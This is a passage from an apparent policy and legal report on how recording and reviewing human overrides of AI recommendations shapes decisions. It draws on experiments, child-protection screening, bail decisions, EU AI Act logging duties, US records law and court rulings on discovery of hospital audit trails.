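|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
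| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55% | 56% |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Contrary to the chilling claim, visibility made people override the AI more often. It also made them less accurate. They spent about two more seconds on each first answer, but the small difference in the accuracy of those answers could be due to chance. They also didn't get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog randomly reversed 14% of the switches in the data on workers whose switches were private. This reduced the accuracy those workers gained from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points gained by workers whose switches were visible. In effect, the workers with visible switches had rejected extra recommendations at random.

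The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. After the task, each chose one quality for the company to praise in public feedback: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. The share choosing confidence was 11.9% when the feedback would not mention AI use, and 25.8% when workers believed it would show whether they had used the AI more than average. Telling some workers that the specialist had already been assured of their good track record did not change how often they used the AI.

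Almog's model also makes the chilling claim precise. In the model, κ is the chance that the AI is right and p is the worker's confidence in their own answer. A worker judged only on accuracy should switch to the AI's answer when p is below κ. If the evaluator also marks workers down for switching, by an amount worth λ in accuracy, the worker switches only when p is below κ − λ. If the evaluator instead marks them down for refusing to switch, λ is negative and the cutoff rises above κ. For example, if the AI is right 85% of the time and the penalty for overriding it is worth 10 percentage points of accuracy, a worker would have to be more than 95% sure before overriding. Someone who was 90% sure would follow the AI, although their own answer was more likely to be right. Either penalty leads to worse decisions because workers no longer aim only at accuracy.

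The workers' fears may have been realistic. Almog had some workers score other workers' records, and based part of their pay on how accurately a worker they rated highly later performed with the same AI. Each additional percentage point of accuracy raised a record's score by about one point, while each additional percentage point of reliance on the AI lowered it by 0.36 points. If workers had expected a penalty of that size in their own evaluations, their cutoff would have fallen from 85% to 49%. Some evaluators may have taken frequent switching as a sign of weaker judgment, but their pay depended partly on how accurate the worker was with the AI's help.

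Money is not the only reason for the effect. In Almog's companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants relied less on the AI and performed worse when they were observed, even though being observed had no financial consequences.

These experiments show that visibility can change people's decisions as well as their explanations. But they contradict the premise that people expect reviewers to be harsher on disagreement. Doctors might behave similarly. Almog cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians read descriptions of colleagues who relied on generative AI and rated their clinical skills lower. A doctor who expects colleagues to read the log might override more, while one who expects an administrator to check compliance might override less.

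The general public may not penalize officials for either following or overriding an algorithm. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy's *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* used two survey experiments with representative US samples to test how people blame judges who use algorithms. The results did not support the expected pattern of blame, whether the judge agreed or disagreed with the algorithm. Judges and caseworkers may still expect blame, and the manager who reads an override report may not share the public's views.

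### Child-protection screeners who felt watched

Staff in Allegheny County described pressure to agree with the AI. Researchers spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors who used the county's screening tool. Some staff had attended or heard about monthly meetings at which an analytics team discussed how often people overrode the high-risk default. They didn't know of an official limit on overrides, but felt they had crossed an unspoken one in some months. Some said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgment, and one explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

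These accounts contain every part of the chilling claim: the staff knew about the statistics, expected someone to review them, thought only overrides would count against them, and changed some decisions as a result. The pressure may also have reached cases that the statistics did not cover. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers saw the same person switch from screening out a report to screening it in after a high score appeared. The screener said "I have to recommend it", although the score was not high enough to trigger the default.

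The findings also suggest other reasons staff agreed with the tool. They had to type an explanation when they overrode the high-risk default, which they found tedious, and they were not sure anyone used the explanations. When they got a reply to their feedback about a score, it often defended the score, and some staff stopped sending feedback. Staff believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had, but they attributed this partly to getting used to it. They also faced pressure to disagree, because investigators sometimes complained about having to visit families for no good reason.

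The interviews covered 13 people and had no comparison group, so they can't show how many decisions changed. The early override rates and the response to the software fault described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggest that staff remained willing to disagree with the AI. A better test would compare override rates before and after the county began discussing them.

If review suppresses overrides in child welfare, the loss could be serious. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that workers' overrides reduced the tool's racial disparities, whether or not the workers intended this. Workers could discount old information that the tool still counted, such as a prison term that had ended ten years earlier.

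### Bail judges and the cost of departing from a recommendation

Judges in Kentucky responded strongly to a recommendation that was very easy to reject. Soon after an arrest, a court employee phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. Judges could already get a risk level from a points-based statistical tool, and in June 2011 a new state law also recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few spoken words such as "flight risk" were enough.

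*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The method of calculating the risk level did not change in that period, and high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, served as a comparison. Decisions not to require money rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which could explain some of the rise. Albright estimates that judges had previously considered it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased decisions not to require money by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

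Albright also looked at people charged with minor offenses who had no risk factors. Judges learn almost nothing new about these people from a risk level, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can say that the law recommended release. Departing from a recommendation could similarly expose a judge to more blame, but Albright's evidence for this is anecdotal. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the study did not measure blame. Judges may instead have treated the law as the legislature's view of how lenient they should be. The requirement to give a reason began at the same time as the recommendation, so the study cannot separate their effects. It also doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the reasons.

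A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms based on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright measured whether judges required money bail, which doesn't show whether defendants stayed in jail, since some can pay.

Elections test the effect of public scrutiny. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that bail judges running for reelection were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Judges who expected voters to be watching seem to have chosen the option that was easier to defend, without making better decisions.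 But voters do not read override logs, and detention may look like the safer choice before an election even without an algorithm.

There is also a good argument for discouraging some overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of the bail judges in the study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Pressure to override less would therefore have improved most judges' decisions but harmed those of the best judges, who were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

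### The experiment nobody seems to have run

In most of this research, something else changed along with the record. Kentucky's judges simultaneously received a recommendation, a duty to consider the risk level and a duty to give reasons. Students in the cockpit experiments had to justify their overall performance. Almog varied only what the evaluator could see, but the workers were sorting images for a stranger, and the software tracked their choices in every group.

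A direct test would randomly assign doctors, underwriters or caseworkers who use the same AI to one of four conditions:

- the software stores nothing that identifies the person;
- it stores each response, but no manager can see it;
- it stores each response, and a manager reviews the overrides;
- it stores each response, and a manager reviews a sample of agreements and overrides.

Everyone would have the same duty to give reasons, so the extra work could not explain differences between the conditions. Comparing the first two conditions would isolate the effect of storage, and comparing the second and third would isolate the effect of review. The cases would need known answers, and some of the AI's recommendations would have to be wrong. In medicine, the researchers would probably have to use simulated patients, because it would be unethical to give a doctor wrong advice about a real one.

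Such an experiment should also count different kinds of error separately. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024), tennis umpires made a different mix of mistakes once a computer could review their calls, and their overall accuracy would not have shown this. A screener might similarly avoid wrongly dismissing reports by investigating more families that pose no danger. Tennis is an imperfect comparison because the computer corrected the umpire's call immediately, while a manager usually reads a log too late to correct the decision.

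*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an ongoing trial due to end in December 2027, asks participants to forecast product demand and varies both their trust in an AI tool and their accountability for its errors. It may show whether people check an AI more carefully when they have to answer for its mistakes, but it does not test the effect of logging.

### Reviewing overrides without punishing them

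Institutions can keep the log and change who reviews it and how. One option is for a reviewer to read a sample of agreements and overrides, without knowing how the cases turned out, and judge whether the decision-maker considered the relevant evidence. This comes close to the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock identified, and it protects someone who had a good reason to override but was unlucky.

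Staff who are judged on their reasoning may learn what a good justification looks like and produce one every time. Judging people only on process may also waste useful information. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than 1,000 participants, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning. But forecasters soon learn whether they were right, and they make enough predictions for luck to even out. Process review seems better suited to child-protection screening, where a screener may wait two years to learn what happened to a family and a single tragedy can dominate how others see their work.

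An institution could show individual overrides to the people who maintain the AI but hide them from the people who decide on promotions and dismissals. Almog's experiment is fairly direct evidence for this, because workers made better decisions when the person who influenced rehiring could not see how often they used the AI. The result would also support this separation where staff fear that overriding the AI looks bad, although nobody has tested that case.

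The separation would make it hard for a bank to stop an underwriter who kept overriding the AI to refuse qualified minority applicants, because nobody with authority over underwriters could see their overrides. The bank could make an exception for suspected discrimination, but staff would trust the separation less if the exceptions were broad or vague. An institution also cannot promise that outsiders will never see the log, unless a legal privilege for safety data covers it.

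**Feedback on agreements as well as overrides.** Suppose a screener makes 400 yes-or-no decisions and a later review finds out which were right:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 324 | 36 | 360 |
| Overrode the AI | 30 | 10 | 40 |

In the full table, the AI was wrong 66 times. The screener caught 30 of those errors, missed 36 and added ten new ones, so the overrides prevented three times as many mistakes as they caused. A manager who reviews only overrides will find just the ten mistakes that came from disagreeing with the AI, and may tell the screener to disagree less. The most useful training would probably be on recognizing the 36 errors the screener missed.

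With this kind of feedback, the bail judges could also have learned whether they were among the 90% whose overrides did worse than the algorithm or the 10% whose overrides did better. Information about the AI's mistakes may itself make people more careful. In an experiment with a business dashboard, people who learned that the system made errors checked its output more thoroughly, but people reminded of their own responsibility did not.

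Staff also need to see that their objections can change the tool. At Partners HealthCare, clinicians' complaints led engineers to repair faulty alert rules. Allegheny's staff came to expect that if they objected to a score, they would be told why it was right. An agency could publish what it did about each group of objections, including the ones it rejected.

An institution cannot get full feedback when one of the choices leaves no outcome to observe, as when a lender refuses a loan or an agency never hears again about a family it did not investigate. For those decisions, the institution could ask people who haven't seen the AI's recommendation for second opinions on a random sample. These reviewers may also be wrong, but concern about their override rate would not influence their judgment.

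## Laws and standards on creating and keeping AI logs

To review a sample of agreements and overrides, an institution needs a log that records both and is kept until the review. A law can require that software be able to log events, that the institution keep the log for some period, or that someone record how the decision-maker responded to the output. Most laws on the subject include one or both of the first two requirements, but few include the third. An institution can therefore comply with most of these laws and still have no record of how decision-makers responded to the AI's scores.

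### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its logging rules to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists, such as assessing creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts the system on the market under its own name, from the deployer, such as the hospital or bank that uses it.

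Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview from a German engineering association, lists three purposes for these logs: detecting risks and major changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

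The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a matching duty for deployers, who must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, so that law may determine how long they keep them. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. Five years after a decision, an investigator could therefore read how a model was designed but might find no record of what it displayed to a particular nurse.

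None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempted systems already on the market unless their design later changed significantly, and set a separate deadline for systems that public authorities use.

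### Whether an override must be logged

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, as VDE summarizes. It does not require anyone to record when they do.

Any implied duty to record overrides may depend on the provider's instructions for use, because Article 26 ties monitoring to them. If the instructions cover only errors and malfunctions, a deployer could follow them without counting overrides. One could still argue that the duty is implied, because deployers must monitor how the system operates, Article 12 requires logs that make this possible, and a deployer can hardly judge human oversight without knowing when people depart from the output. The last of these points is persuasive.

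The wording of the Act also counts against an implied duty. Article 12 sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance, for example by their faces. The log must identify the people who verified a match, but the list does not include what they concluded. Lawmakers evidently knew how to require information about human reviewers, and did so for this one kind of system. Article 26 also requires police who use such a system on recorded material to document each use in the case file. There is no equivalent rule for a patient's chart or a loan file.

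The six-month duty covers logs that the AI system itself generates, so it may also miss overrides made in other software. If a doctor dismisses a sepsis score in the hospital's record software, the AI system's log may contain only the score, because nothing requires the record software to send the dismissal back.

*prEN 18229-1*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for the provider or an authority to check that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that requirement without showing what the nurse did. But the draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that fails to occur. A nurse's failure to answer an alert could therefore qualify,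 if the provider's hazard analysis identified it as worth logging.

*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a companion draft on human oversight from the German standards body DIN, has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. Its clause on documenting manual review appears under biometric identification.

The Act probably does not expressly require override logs outside biometric identification. If the AI product has its own "reject" button, the provider will probably log the click, but Articles 12, 14 and 26 do not require a record of the reason. Deployers still have practical reasons to record more. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organizational chart does not prove oversight, and that the evidence should include a named reviewer, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Article 86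 also gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role. A bank would struggle to explain that role accurately if it didn't know whether its underwriter had followed the AI's score.

### Rules in the US and Canada

Most North American rules on records predate AI and cover its outputs only indirectly:

| Rule | What must exist | Minimum retention | Human response |
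|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US consumer loans) | Recorded information used to evaluate the application | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant | Any written reasons for refusal |
| HIPAA Security Rule (US hospitals) | A way to record activity in systems with patient data | None stated for logs | Not required |
| Federal Records Act (US federal agencies) | Adequate documentation of decisions | Set by an approved schedule | Not mentioned separately |
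| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Documentation of automated decisions | Set by government records rules | A questionnaire asks about override logs |
| California Senate Bill 524 (AI-drafted police reports) | The AI's first draft and an audit trail | As long as the official report | The officer's signed report |

Regulation B requires lenders to keep any score they used in the loan file, along with an underwriter's notes if they were part of the evaluation. It doesn't require anyone to mark a decision as an override. A reader can infer an override by comparing the score and decision with the lender's cutoff, but the lender may not store the cutoff with each application. The official commentary also lets lenders with computerized systems skip keeping copies of documents if they can regenerate the information. That is reasonable for a letter, but risky for a score if the lender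 has since replaced the model.

**Hospital logs.** The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data. It also requires them to keep certain documentation, such as written security policies, for six years. Some hospitals apply the six-year period to audit logs, but the rule does not clearly require this. The Department of Veterans Affairs, as described earlier, keeps its detailed alert tables for 30 days. Hospitals in Medicare must keep the medical record itself for at least five years, and state law may require longer. Federal certification covers what the record software can do and sets no retention period.

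**Government files.** The Federal Records Act covers recorded information, in any format, that is evidence of an agency's decisions. Agencies may destroy these records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives. A general schedule lets them discard "intermediary" records, which exist only to help create a later record, unless they are needed as evidence of decision-making. A risk score that an official considered therefore seems to be protected, but a temporary file used to compute it might not be. The agency makes the initial classification, however, and an official who sees the score as only a step toward the decision may discard it. State and county agencies, including child-protection offices, follow their own states' records laws.

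Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal agencies that use automated systems to make or assist administrative decisions. At the two highest of its four impact levels, a human must make the final decision. Agencies determine their level with a questionnaire that includes questions on whether the system's audit trail records all its recommendations and whether there is a process to log overrides. Answering "yes" adds points to a "mitigation" score, and an agency that earns at least 80% of the available points has its impact score cut by 15%. This gives agencies an incentive to log overrides, because a lower score can put them at a lower impact level with fewer obligations. However, an agency can answer "no" and still earn enough points from other questions.

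Recent state laws more often require a human to make the decision than require a record of how it was made. Arizona's House Bill 2175 (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to review certain denials individually and use independent judgment. Texas Senate Bill 1188 (2025) requires clinicians who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. Neither law requires a log of disagreements between the human and the AI.

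Under California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, when police use generative AI to write an official report, the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage the AI drew on. Comparing the draft with the signed report shows what the officer changed, but not why. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have also required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This covers the systems' outputs, whether managers followed or rejected them.

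### When the log expires before the claim

Suppose that a German hospital and a US lender each delete their records at the first date the law appears to allow:

| Event | Medical case (Germany) | Credit case (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | March 1, 2029: a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert, and the patient later loses a leg | March 1, 2027: an underwriter refuses an applicant with a passing score and sends the notice |
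| Deletion | September 1, 2029: the hospital deletes the AI log after six months | April 1, 2029: the lender deletes the loan file after 25 months |
| Claim | October 1, 2031: the patient sues | February 1, 2032: the applicant sues for discrimination |
| Deadline for the claim | December 31, 2032, if the patient knew the relevant facts in 2029 | March 1, 2032 |

The German time limit for the patient's claim is generally three years, counted from the end of the year in which the patient learned of the facts. The limit under ECOA, the US lending discrimination law, is five years, and both claims are on time. In the US, a duty to preserve evidence applies once a lawsuit is expected, but we assume here that neither institution expected one.

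In the medical case, the hospital still has the chart, because German law requires it to keep patient files for ten years after treatment. The chart holds the laboratory results, the treatment and the doctors' notes. The hospital has lost the score as shown, the model version, the time the alert appeared and the nurse's answer, unless staff or software copied them into the chart. The patient may be unable to prove that there was a warning. The lost log could also have helped the nurse by showing that the alert appeared for only a few seconds or that the score was just above the threshold. The documentation that the provider keeps for ten years would describe the model, but rerunning the model would require the old version and the inputs as they stood that morning.

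The hospital may also have deleted its log too early. Six months is the minimum, and the retention period must suit the system's purpose. If any identified hazard involves irreversible harm, the CEN draft requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The loss of a leg is obvious within days, but it can take years to establish that a dismissed alert contributed to it.

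Much more is gone in the credit case. The applicant may still have the refusal letter, but the lender no longer has the application, the score, the underwriter's notes or its own copy of the reasons. To show different treatment, she needs the files of similar applicants whom the lender approved, and those from early 2027 are gone too. If the loan was a mortgage, federal data may still show the system's recommendation and the lender's decision. For a car loan, summary statistics may be all that is left.

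From 1976, ECOA gave applicants two years to sue, so a 25-month record retention period covered the whole time limit. Congress extended the limit to five years in 2010, but the retention period stayed at 25 months.

### What ISO/IEC 24970 asks software to log

ISO/IEC 24970 is a planned international standard on AI system logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage, but a July list from Luxembourg's standards portal, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), still showed it as under development. The CEN draft builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a European standard of this kind, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to European Parliament Research, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality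 management, had been published there by October 2026.

The 2025 draft has three groups of triggers, which DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) sets out in its table of contents:

- ordinary operation, such as a user's request, its result, a software error or an unusual input;
- automated monitoring, such as signs of bias or of a model drifting away from its original behavior;
- human oversight, which VDE describes as interventions by users or operators.

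An override made inside the AI product would fit the last group. The entry should have a time, an identifier for the component and, where privacy permits, the user's identity. Most of the other information VDE describes is about errors: the message, its severity, and how the system recovered. This helps an engineer find out why a sepsis model stopped running. It is less useful when a nurse rejects a valid score, because the listed items don't include the reason or the nurse's own earlier view.

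The draft doesn't settle how long to keep logs either. It reserves long-term storage for logs that laws or regulations require, so a company still has to check the law, where it may find the six-month minimum.

### Reviewability and the decisions around the model

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) focuses on the institution rather than the software. It draws on English administrative law, under which courts review how a public body reached its decision. Its framework treats an automated decision as a process that runs from commissioning the system, through choosing data and building and testing the model, to individual decisions, their effects and any investigation. At each stage, the institution identifies which technical and human elements someone may later need to review, and arranges to record them. The framework is meant for companies as well as public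 bodies.

For the sepsis alert, the framework would call for records that no software generates automatically: why the hospital bought the model, who set the threshold, what training nurses received, and what managers did when nurses complained. If the hospital had set the threshold so low that most alerts were false, a log showing only the nurse's click would make the failure look like hers. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead people about where a problem lies. They use the term "unwitting opacity" for gaps that arise because nobody thought to record the organizational side.

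They also argue that the right record depends on who will read it, since a court, a regulator and a professional body need different accounts. This is sensible but hard to apply, because the hospital has to choose what to record before it knows which dispute will arise. It may also want to leave out whatever might embarrass it. A standard with a fixed list of what to record is cruder but gives it less room to do so. The two approaches work best together, with the software logging outputs and responses automatically and the institution documenting the choices behind them.

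### Objections about privacy and cost

A log of every AI output and human response contains sensitive facts about patients and applicants, and it records what employees do minute by minute. Cobbe and colleagues also warn about surveillance, and add that indiscriminate recording can defeat its own purpose by making important information hard to find. EU data protection law requires organizations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as they need it.

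Storage cost is a weak reason not to log scores and alerts. A hospital that scored 500 patients every hour would create 12,000 entries a day. At 5 kilobytes each, a year of entries would take up about 22 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The objection is stronger for audio and images, since a 15-minute recording at one megabyte per minute takes as much space as 3,000 of those entries. The larger expenses are probably staff time, security, and searching the log on request.

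The privacy objection is more serious, but it applies less to a record of the decision itself than to recordings and unused drafts. To understand one decision, a reader mostly needs a short entry with the output as shown, the model version, the person, their response, the reason and the time. Much of the patient information behind the decision is already in the chart. An institution could keep the entry until the deadline for claims has passed, delete recordings and unused drafts much sooner, and limit who sees staff names. Under EU data protection law, the right to have data erased does not apply where someone needs the data for a legal claim, but the institution would still have to justify the retention period it chose.

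Deleting inputs early makes it impossible to test whether the score was correct or to recalculate it after discovering a software fault, as analysts did in Allegheny County. Keeping a dated copy of the inputs adds little to what the hospital already stores when a model uses only a few dozen laboratory results and vital signs. But if a tool listens to the whole appointment, the input is the conversation itself, and a patient might reasonably prefer that the hospital delete it, even if that makes a later claim harder to prove.

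## Obtaining AI outputs and override logs through lawsuits and records requests

People affected by an institution's decisions usually have no copy of its AI logs, even if the institution has kept them. In the US, they have two main ways to get one. A person who sues can demand documents and data through discovery, and anyone can ask a government agency for its records under public-records laws.

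### What the discovery test allows

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side in a lawsuit can obtain information that is relevant to a claim or defense, proportional to the needs of the case, and not privileged. A privilege lets someone withhold relevant information, such as a lawyer's advice. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the side seeking information must first show that it is relevant, and the side resisting must then show that it is irrelevant or too burdensome to produce. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The information does not have to be admissible at trial.

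Most malpractice suits are in state courts, where the rules are similar. Suppose a patient sues a hospital because a doctor dismissed a sepsis alert. She might ask for four things:

| Item | What it could show | Main obstacle | How hard to obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output as shown | What the doctor knew | The hospital may not have stored it | Easiest, if it exists |
| Override log for her case | Who dismissed the alert, when, and for what stated reason | Some courts first want evidence that the chart is incomplete | Usually obtainable |
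| Override statistics for all cases | Whether doctors dismissed this alert routinely | Other patients' privacy, privilege, doubts about relevance | Harder |
| The model | Why it produced the score | Trade secrets, doubts about relevance, a vendor outside the lawsuit | Hardest |

The first two items are small, concern the patient herself, and bear directly on the doctor's decision. The statistics concern other patients, so the hospital can argue that they don't show what happened to her. Her request would be easier to grant if she limited it to one alert in one department over six months, with names removed. In *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?* (Kusterbeck, 2023), informatics professor Dean Sittig says that clinicians override most decision support more than 90% of the time. The doctor could use a similar rate at this hospital to argue that dismissing the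 alert was normal, and the patient could use it to argue that the hospital knew its alerts weren't working.

Whether the model is relevant depends on what the patient alleges. If she claims the doctor was careless, the model's code adds little, because the doctor saw only the score. If she sues the developer over a defective model, the code and test results could be central to the case.

### Rulings on hospital audit trails

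Hospital audit trails are the closest precedent for override logs, since software creates both automatically and neither normally appears in the chart. Bricker Graydon's *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records in malpractice case* describes an early federal ruling, *Borum v. Smith* (2017). A woman had killed herself three weeks after a doctor prescribed an antidepressant. Her estate alleged that the defendants had failed to monitor her closely, and it asked to inspect the electronic record system on site. The defendants objected that an inspection would violate the hospital group's software license with Epic, copyright law and HIPAA, the health privacy law. The judge rejected all three objections and ordered the inspection and a printout of the entire audit trail.

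The law firm Bricker Graydon questions why the estate needed an inspection if it had the complete audit trail. One possible reason is that an audit trail lists events but doesn't show what the screen looked like, which could matter if a doctor claims a warning was easy to miss.

The judge refused to make the hospital group create a hypothetical test patient, because discovery is for learning facts that already exist. A court could refuse to make a hospital run its sepsis model on invented patients for the same reason. It is less clear whether a court would refuse to order a rerun on the plaintiff's own data, because the result would be new but would concern a real decision.

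*Vargas v. Lee*, a 2019 New York appeal, concerned a man who had foot surgery at a Brooklyn hospital and later lost his leg below the knee. He asked for the audit trail from May 1, 2012, the day of the surgery, to May 17. The trial court refused because he had not shown that the trail was necessary and useful. The appeals court held that this standard was too high and that he only had to show the trail was reasonably likely to contain relevant evidence. The trail could help show what care he received after the operation and whether the hospital's records were complete and unaltered.

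The hospital had three main objections:

- The request was too burdensome. Its vice president of information technology said in an affidavit that compiling the trail would be "time-consuming". The court found this too vague to prove an undue burden.
- The trail duplicated records he already had. The hospital had produced more than 1,400 pages, but it did not substantiate this claim.
- Some of the trail would be useless to him. The court noted that the hospital did not deny that other parts concerned his care.

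*Vargas* did not make audit trails available on request. A 2025 trial ruling published by the New York State Courts quotes another appeals court, which held that *Vargas* merely applied settled law. Under that ruling, a patient who wants the trail before trying other discovery methods must make a good-faith showing of a problem with the records, such as missing pages. In another 2025 case published by the New York State Courts, the judge found that the plaintiffs had shown enough. *The Oklahoma Bar Journal* (2025) reports that Oklahoma has no statute or appellate ruling on whether patients can obtain audit logs, although many of its trial courts have faced the question.

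This requirement could be a problem for a patient who wants an override log, because a chart can have every page and still omit an alert that the hospital never intended to put there. The patient would do better to argue that the log is relevant because it shows what the doctor knew, which was part of the reasoning in *Vargas*.

### Filtered exports and missing logs

The audit trail a hospital produces in a lawsuit can be incomplete. In *Burnette v. Nockels* (Appellate Court of Illinois, 2025), a woman went to Loyola University Medical Center for lower-back surgery but was operated on in her upper back instead. Loyola gave her an audit trail in five spreadsheets. Her technical consultant said it lacked at least four standard fields and seemed to include only a handful of the event types that Epic's software commonly records. It also ended in January 2022, so it could not show whether anyone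 had changed the records after that.

Loyola denied filtering the data but offered no affidavit from its own technical staff. The trial court ordered it to extract the data again under the supervision of her consultant, who estimated that this would take no more than three hours. Loyola appealed, arguing that HIPAA gives patients a right to their medical records but not to audit trails. The appeals court upheld the order in December 2025. It held that HIPAA's right of access was irrelevant because the state's discovery rules govern what people can obtain in a lawsuit. A patient who has not sued cannot use those rules.

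If a hospital exports only the log entries for opening and editing a chart, the export might omit the entries showing that an AI alert was displayed and dismissed, and a reader could wrongly conclude that no alert appeared. A lawyer who wants alert data should therefore request it explicitly.

Hospitals may also say that the log no longer exists. In the New York Appellate Division's *Harms v. Lewis* (2026), representatives of two healthcare institutions had sworn that the audit trails were unavailable. The court ruled for the institutions in an earlier appeal in 2023, partly because it accepted their explanations. But some of the same representatives contradicted parts of their affidavits when the plaintiff's lawyers questioned them under oath, and their answers suggested that some of the data might still exist. In April 2026 the court upheld an order for further discovery, including the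 institutions' policies on preserving audit trails and testimony from people who understood them.

Sometimes a company outside the lawsuit holds the log. In *Peck v. Chung* (published by the New York State Courts), another New York malpractice case, the record-system vendor CureMD held audit data that the plaintiffs wanted. In February 2026 the judge subpoenaed CureMD but declined to make the doctor's side pay for the plaintiffs' expert to inspect the vendor's records. Patients who want AI outputs from a vendor's server may face similar extra steps and costs.

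### AI alerts and chatbot questions

There seems to be no published ruling from 2025 or 2026 on whether a hospital must produce its log of AI alerts, or whether a clinician must hand over questions typed into a chatbot. Lawyers have to argue from the audit-trail rulings and from AI disputes in other fields.

In the closest dispute over chatbot prompts, an expert for CLF, the plaintiff in an environmental case, had used ChatGPT to analyze documents. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports that in May a federal magistrate judge ordered CLF to produce the prompts because they were part of the expert's method. CLF objected that the prompts did not exist and that an agreement between the parties protected them. The district court then paused the order while it considered the objection. According to Alston & Bird, the expert's research assistant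 said he had not kept a complete log of prompts and outputs, and the defendants argued that the court should consider penalties.

In publishers' copyright suit against OpenAI, the judge ordered the company to produce ChatGPT output logs despite its objections about privacy and burden, according to Anderson Kill. By contrast, the Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports that a New York judge denied access to one user's chat records, treating the chats as protected legal research and preparation for a lawsuit.

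These rulings suggest that the purpose of a chatbot question affects whether it is protected. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient's fever is treating the patient, not preparing for a lawsuit, so the New York judge's reason would not apply. Like the output of a sepsis alert, the question is also relevant because it shows what the doctor considered. If the doctor is sued and then asks the chatbot how to defend the decision, the argument for protection is much stronger.

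### Privileges and trade secrets

Hospitals have two main privileges that might cover override data. State peer-review laws generally protect the work of committees that evaluate the quality of care, so that staff can speak frankly about mistakes. Protection for an incident report can depend on why someone wrote it. According to *The Oklahoma Bar Journal*, a report made in the ordinary course of business is generally discoverable in Oklahoma, but one made exclusively for a lawsuit or peer review may not be. By that reasoning, the automatic log of a dismissed alert is probably discoverable, while a committee's analysis of why doctors dismiss the alert may be protected.

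The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created the federal privilege for "patient safety work product", which includes material that a healthcare provider prepares for and reports to a patient safety organization, a listed body that analyzes errors. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or other original records. A hospital's original override log is not privileged, though a copy sent to such an organization may be.

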